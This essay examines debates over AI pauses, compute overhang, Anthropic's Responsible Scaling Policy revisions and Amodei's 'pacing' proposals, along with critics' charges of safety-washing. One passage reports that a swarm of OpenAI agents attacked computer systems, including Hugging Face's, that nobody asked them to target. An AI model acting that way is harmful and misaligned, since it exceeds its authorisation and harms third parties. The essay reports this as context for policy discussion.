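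The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Its introduction describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Security strong enough to resist well-resourced state attackers, for instance, became mainly a recommendation for the industry. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

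This argument combines the racing objection with the 2023 argument about access to frontier models, and it counts only against one developer pausing alone. Anthropic promised to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same. An overhang argument would also have counted against a joint pause.

The second reason Williams and Freund report is a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Conditional pauses generally have this weakness when the developer judges its own tests. An unconditional pause avoids it because its start doesn't depend on test results.

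In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) added that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high. Slower studies, including an extensive laboratory trial, were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it found that its uncertainty made it hard to argue that others should act too. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation, and said that some safeguards might be impossible for a single company to achieve.

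The announcement never mentions overhang, but its account of the political climate is relevant to Hubinger's plan. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but safety had won little support in the US federal government. The binding limits meant to replace voluntary promises had not arrived. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but conceded that people could easily have seen them as "binding ourselves to the mast".

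Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He wanted companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want them to halt training.

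He also thought the pause proposals of 2023 had "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. But he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

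This is the research-time argument alone, with no reference to chips or to a jump after a pause. It is a valid reason to slow down later rather than earlier, but Amodei overstates it. In March 2023 his company described useful safety research on its existing models, and it had begun to study how their behaviour changed with scale. That research may have been worth less per month than research today, but it was worth much more than the comparison with bacteria implies.

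One commentator, Thompson (2026), did connect Amodei's proposal with overhangs, but in a different sense of the word. *Frontier Overhangs* suggests that pacing may be sincere but would also help the leading companies strategically, by giving them time to reduce overhangs caused by the advance of their models. In the argument against pauses, restraint creates the overhang.

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. The first reason repeats the racing objection, and none of the three concerns what would accumulate during a pause. He also does not treat competition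 with China as a reason to reject every kind of restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts his reply that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

The measures he proposes would create only small overhangs. One is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Training would continue and the chips would stay in use. If the rule suddenly lapsed, developers could start using their newest models for this purpose roughly two or three months sooner, no matter how many years the rule had been in force.

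Anthropic agreed to try a 14-day waiting period and to delay a pretraining run (the first and largest stage of training a model) by six weeks while continuing its other research. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect. If the estimate is even roughly right, a developer that delays one part of its work while continuing the rest loses very little time. The jump afterwards would also be small, because six weeks of growth at the fourfold annual rate would make the delayed run about 17 per cent larger.

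## The charge that overhang excused continued scaling

Some critics accuse AI executives of using the overhang argument as an excuse to move fast. Others accuse supporters of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) of making continued scaling look responsible. People often merge these accusations, but either could be true without the other. Sam Altman of OpenAI made his overhang argument seven months before any company had an RSP, and the word "overhang" never appears in the texts that launched RSPs.

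### Altman's argument and his chips

Altman made the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay about OpenAI's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans. He wrote that AGI might come soon or late, and that the takeoff from there to much more powerful systems might be slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff would be safest. One reason was that an early arrival would probably leave "less of a compute overhang", since the world has more and cheaper chips every year.

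The rest of OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* is more cautious. Altman called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run. He thought the leading developers might at some point have to agree to limit growth in the compute they use for new models, and that slowing down together at critical moments would probably be important. So he wanted speed early on and restraint later, which is close to the case for a later pause.

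Within a year Altman was trying to increase the world's supply of chips. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024) reported on 20 January that he was seeking billions of dollars for a network of chip factories because he expected a lasting shortage. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted up to $7 trillion and was talking to investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. Daniel (2024) noted that $7 trillion was 13 times the world's chip sales in 2023.

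The journalist Garrison Lovely quickly pointed out the conflict in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. He predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even one per cent of it would nearly double a year's spending on chip-making equipment. More chips would mean a larger overhang, which Altman had said he wanted to avoid. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind, it would be great to hear about it. One reader shared a blunter view, that "we won't believe" a company that pleads overhang while multiplying its investment in hardware.

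OpenAI kept seeking more hardware. In a later comment under his article, Lovely noted that the company had secured up to $1.5 trillion of compute deals in 2025. In 2026, Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* gave the first test results for Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run finished models.

Some of Lovely's readers defended Altman. One argued that the danger comes from chips that sit idle and then all go to AI at once. If every new chip goes straight to an AI developer, this reader said, people can see what each increase in compute does before the next one arrives. Somebody who works on AI chips added that these chips suit only certain kinds of model, so a surprising new type of AI might not run well on them.

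Another reader replied that anyone who fears large stockpiles of chips should not manufacture more of them. The reader imagined all the progress of the next century happening tonight, in which case AGI would come very early and the takeoff would last a day. The reader also imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years and then carrying on, in which case AGI would come late but the takeoff would be no faster. Whether speeding up progress slows the takeoff therefore depends on what people speed up. Anyone who thinks that a shortage of chips keeps a takeoff slow, as Altman apparently did in 2023, should want to speed up everything except chip production.

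This reply is convincing, but it doesn't prove that Altman was insincere in 2023. He may have changed his mind, or decided that OpenAI's own shortage mattered more. The argument was also already fairly common at OpenAI in its early days, according to Paul Christiano, who used to work there and thought in hindsight that the effect was real. But some readers suspected from the start that Altman was rationalising what he wanted to do anyway. One noticed that OpenAI said it had delayed releasing GPT-4 to avoid accelerating the field, which is odd if early AGI is safer. Altman may well have believed the argument, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have based its decisions on it.

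Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are harsher on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call overhang Altman's "excuse" for rushing ahead and think his pursuit of hardware showed that it was hollow. But they also recommend judging such arguments on their merits, and they give separate reasons for rejecting this one. They argue that intelligence probably has thresholds, so an AI that needs a large share of the world's compute might be clever enough to design much better algorithms and chips. Thousands of fast-thinking AIs could soon follow. Efficiency has plenty of room to improve, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human uses about as much power as a large light bulb. And if training requires so much hardware, that hardware can run a great many copies of the AI once training ends, so hurrying does not prevent an overhang.

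Someone who only fears the sudden end of a pause could accept all these objections to hurrying towards AGI. Altman's conduct can't settle whether the overhang argument is sound either, because people can offer a sound argument insincerely. But his conduct does bear on one premise, that hardware will keep improving whether or not AI does. AI companies' spending is now a large part of the reason hardware improves.

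### Overhang as an answer to every pause

A later complaint on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, begins with a request that people stop appealing to compute overhang. Its author argues that AI progress has greatly accelerated chip manufacturing and even led companies to try to restart nuclear power plants.

The author also complained about how people argue. If someone wants to stop until safety research catches up, an opponent with a few figures about overhang can seem to have won outright. The author thought overhang should instead be used to check the details of a particular proposal, and accused some people of using it as an excuse to support whatever mostly benefits AI capabilities. This accusation had nothing to do with RSPs.

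One reader replied that overhang could still matter if governments pause only after AI has caused mass unemployment. By then AI might be close to automating AI research, and small improvements in algorithms could make the pause impossible to maintain. The author answered that three things would all have to be true: mass unemployment is by far the most likely trigger for a pause, AI at that stage is on the verge of automating research, and the pause lasts long enough for chips to pile up but not long enough for safety research to achieve much. The reader thought the first two were likely but was much less sure about the timing. Since the example is about a late pause, it is no reason to prefer waiting.

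### Did RSPs make scaling look safe?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (October 2023), Leahy and Gabe made the accusation about RSPs without mentioning overhang. They complained that many people in AI safety privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but were much more vocal in support of RSPs. They said this allowed others to treat a stop as a fringe demand and conclude that there was an acceptable way to keep scaling. They singled out Christiano for his silence and wrote that people were using his RSPs to "safety-wash scaling".

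They added that anyone could prove them wrong by saying publicly that a saner world would stop. As one reader pointed out, Christiano published his views on a pause at almost the same time. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he called an immediate pause the safest course in an ideal world. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies were likely to volunteer. He thought a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but conceded that people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it caused a 1 per cent risk of extinction.

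Karnofsky wrote the same month that RSPs were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves. He disclosed his ties to Anthropic and OpenAI in the same post.

Other readers objected to the word "lying". One wrote that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most people at the AI companies and at Open Philanthropy really believed that all progress should stop. If they did not, they were not hiding that view by staying silent.

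Christiano's and Karnofsky's statements are a good answer to the charge of concealment but a weaker one to the charge of safety-washing, because a company can cite its RSP without repeating the caveats of the people who designed it.

A commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* similarly worried that policymakers would hear about an ideal RSP and think too favourably of Anthropic's actual policy. A good RSP would name its tests, state what happens if a model fails them and give evidence that the safeguards will work. Anthropic's was much vaguer, and for the most dangerous systems it largely promised to work out the details later. The commenter also thought Anthropic and METR were making a moratorium less likely by calling it unrealistic, but was not convinced that anyone was doing this on purpose. Someone else disliked the name "responsible scaling policy" because it implies that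 scaling will continue, just as "responsible fishing policy" implies that fishing will.

Neither reader brought up overhang. Hubinger, who had helped draft Anthropic's policy, replied that he did not think pauses were bad or that RSPs were enough on their own. He said he was glad people were asking for more, and that good RSPs were the most effective way he knew to get a pause.

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen made both accusations in a long case against the researchers who left OpenAI to found or advise Anthropic, which Ellen said was not a balanced analysis. Ellen claimed that the group had justified scaling up OpenAI's GPT models partly by saying that it would reduce the hardware overhang. The evidence about Anthropic is thin. Ellen cites Christiano's recollection of OpenAI and Altman's 2023 essay, which Christiano, Karnofsky and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had read in draft. Neither shows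 a founder of Anthropic making or endorsing the argument. Ellen's objection to the argument itself is stronger. OpenAI's demand led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so early scaling added to the hardware it was supposed to use up.

Ellen's case against RSPs doesn't depend on overhang. Supporters had presented RSPs as good enough for the time being and as groundwork for regulation. But Anthropic opposed the original version of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. It wanted the state to hold companies liable after a catastrophe instead of enforcing standards beforehand. Anthropic weakly supported the amended bill, which the governor vetoed. This is better evidence than Leahy and Gabe had, because it shows how a company with an RSP responded to a proposed binding rule. It still doesn't show that lawmakers would have gone further if RSPs had never existed.

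Ellen combined the accusations in a comment on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. Ellen wrote that alignment researchers kept repeating a poorly grounded claim about overhang in a way that weakened efforts to restrict AI companies, and that RSPs helped those companies shape their own regulation. Christiano had given some cause for this criticism by mentioning catch-up growth in the post, though he defended RSPs on other grounds.

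### A promise that its author can rewrite

The accusation about RSPs gained force in February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped the commitment to pause. People then argued about whether the company had ever really made one. Zvi Mowshowitz collected much of the exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed to a 2023 conversation in which a reader complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the reader could not have read the policy. Habryka added that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In his view, a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed to pausing.

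Hubinger answered that he had been describing where the policy drew its lines and had never said they could not move. He also said people should now put less faith in RSPs, because his case for them had always depended on regulation, which had become extremely unlikely.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, wrote that a voluntary pause without regulation had never been a core goal of RSPs. He also denied that Anthropic could revise its policy whenever it liked, saying that he had started pushing for this revision a year earlier and that it had taken a great deal of work. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded that many employees had made the commitments sound much more ironclad in 2023 and 2024 than they turned out to be, that this deserved criticism, and that he was among those who had acted poorly. But he thought Habryka's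 example from Hubinger was a bad one.

Neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking a promise it had benefited from. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas replied that the aim had been to make such rules easier to write into law.

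Christiano observed in 2023 that Anthropic could change its policy by publishing the change and getting its board's approval, and he wanted effective independent oversight. A policy of this kind can still influence a company, because revising it is slow and embarrassing. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's earlier policy with safeguards against misuse that the company would not otherwise have built. But such a policy can't guarantee a pause, because a company has the strongest reason to rewrite its promise when keeping it would hurt the company most.
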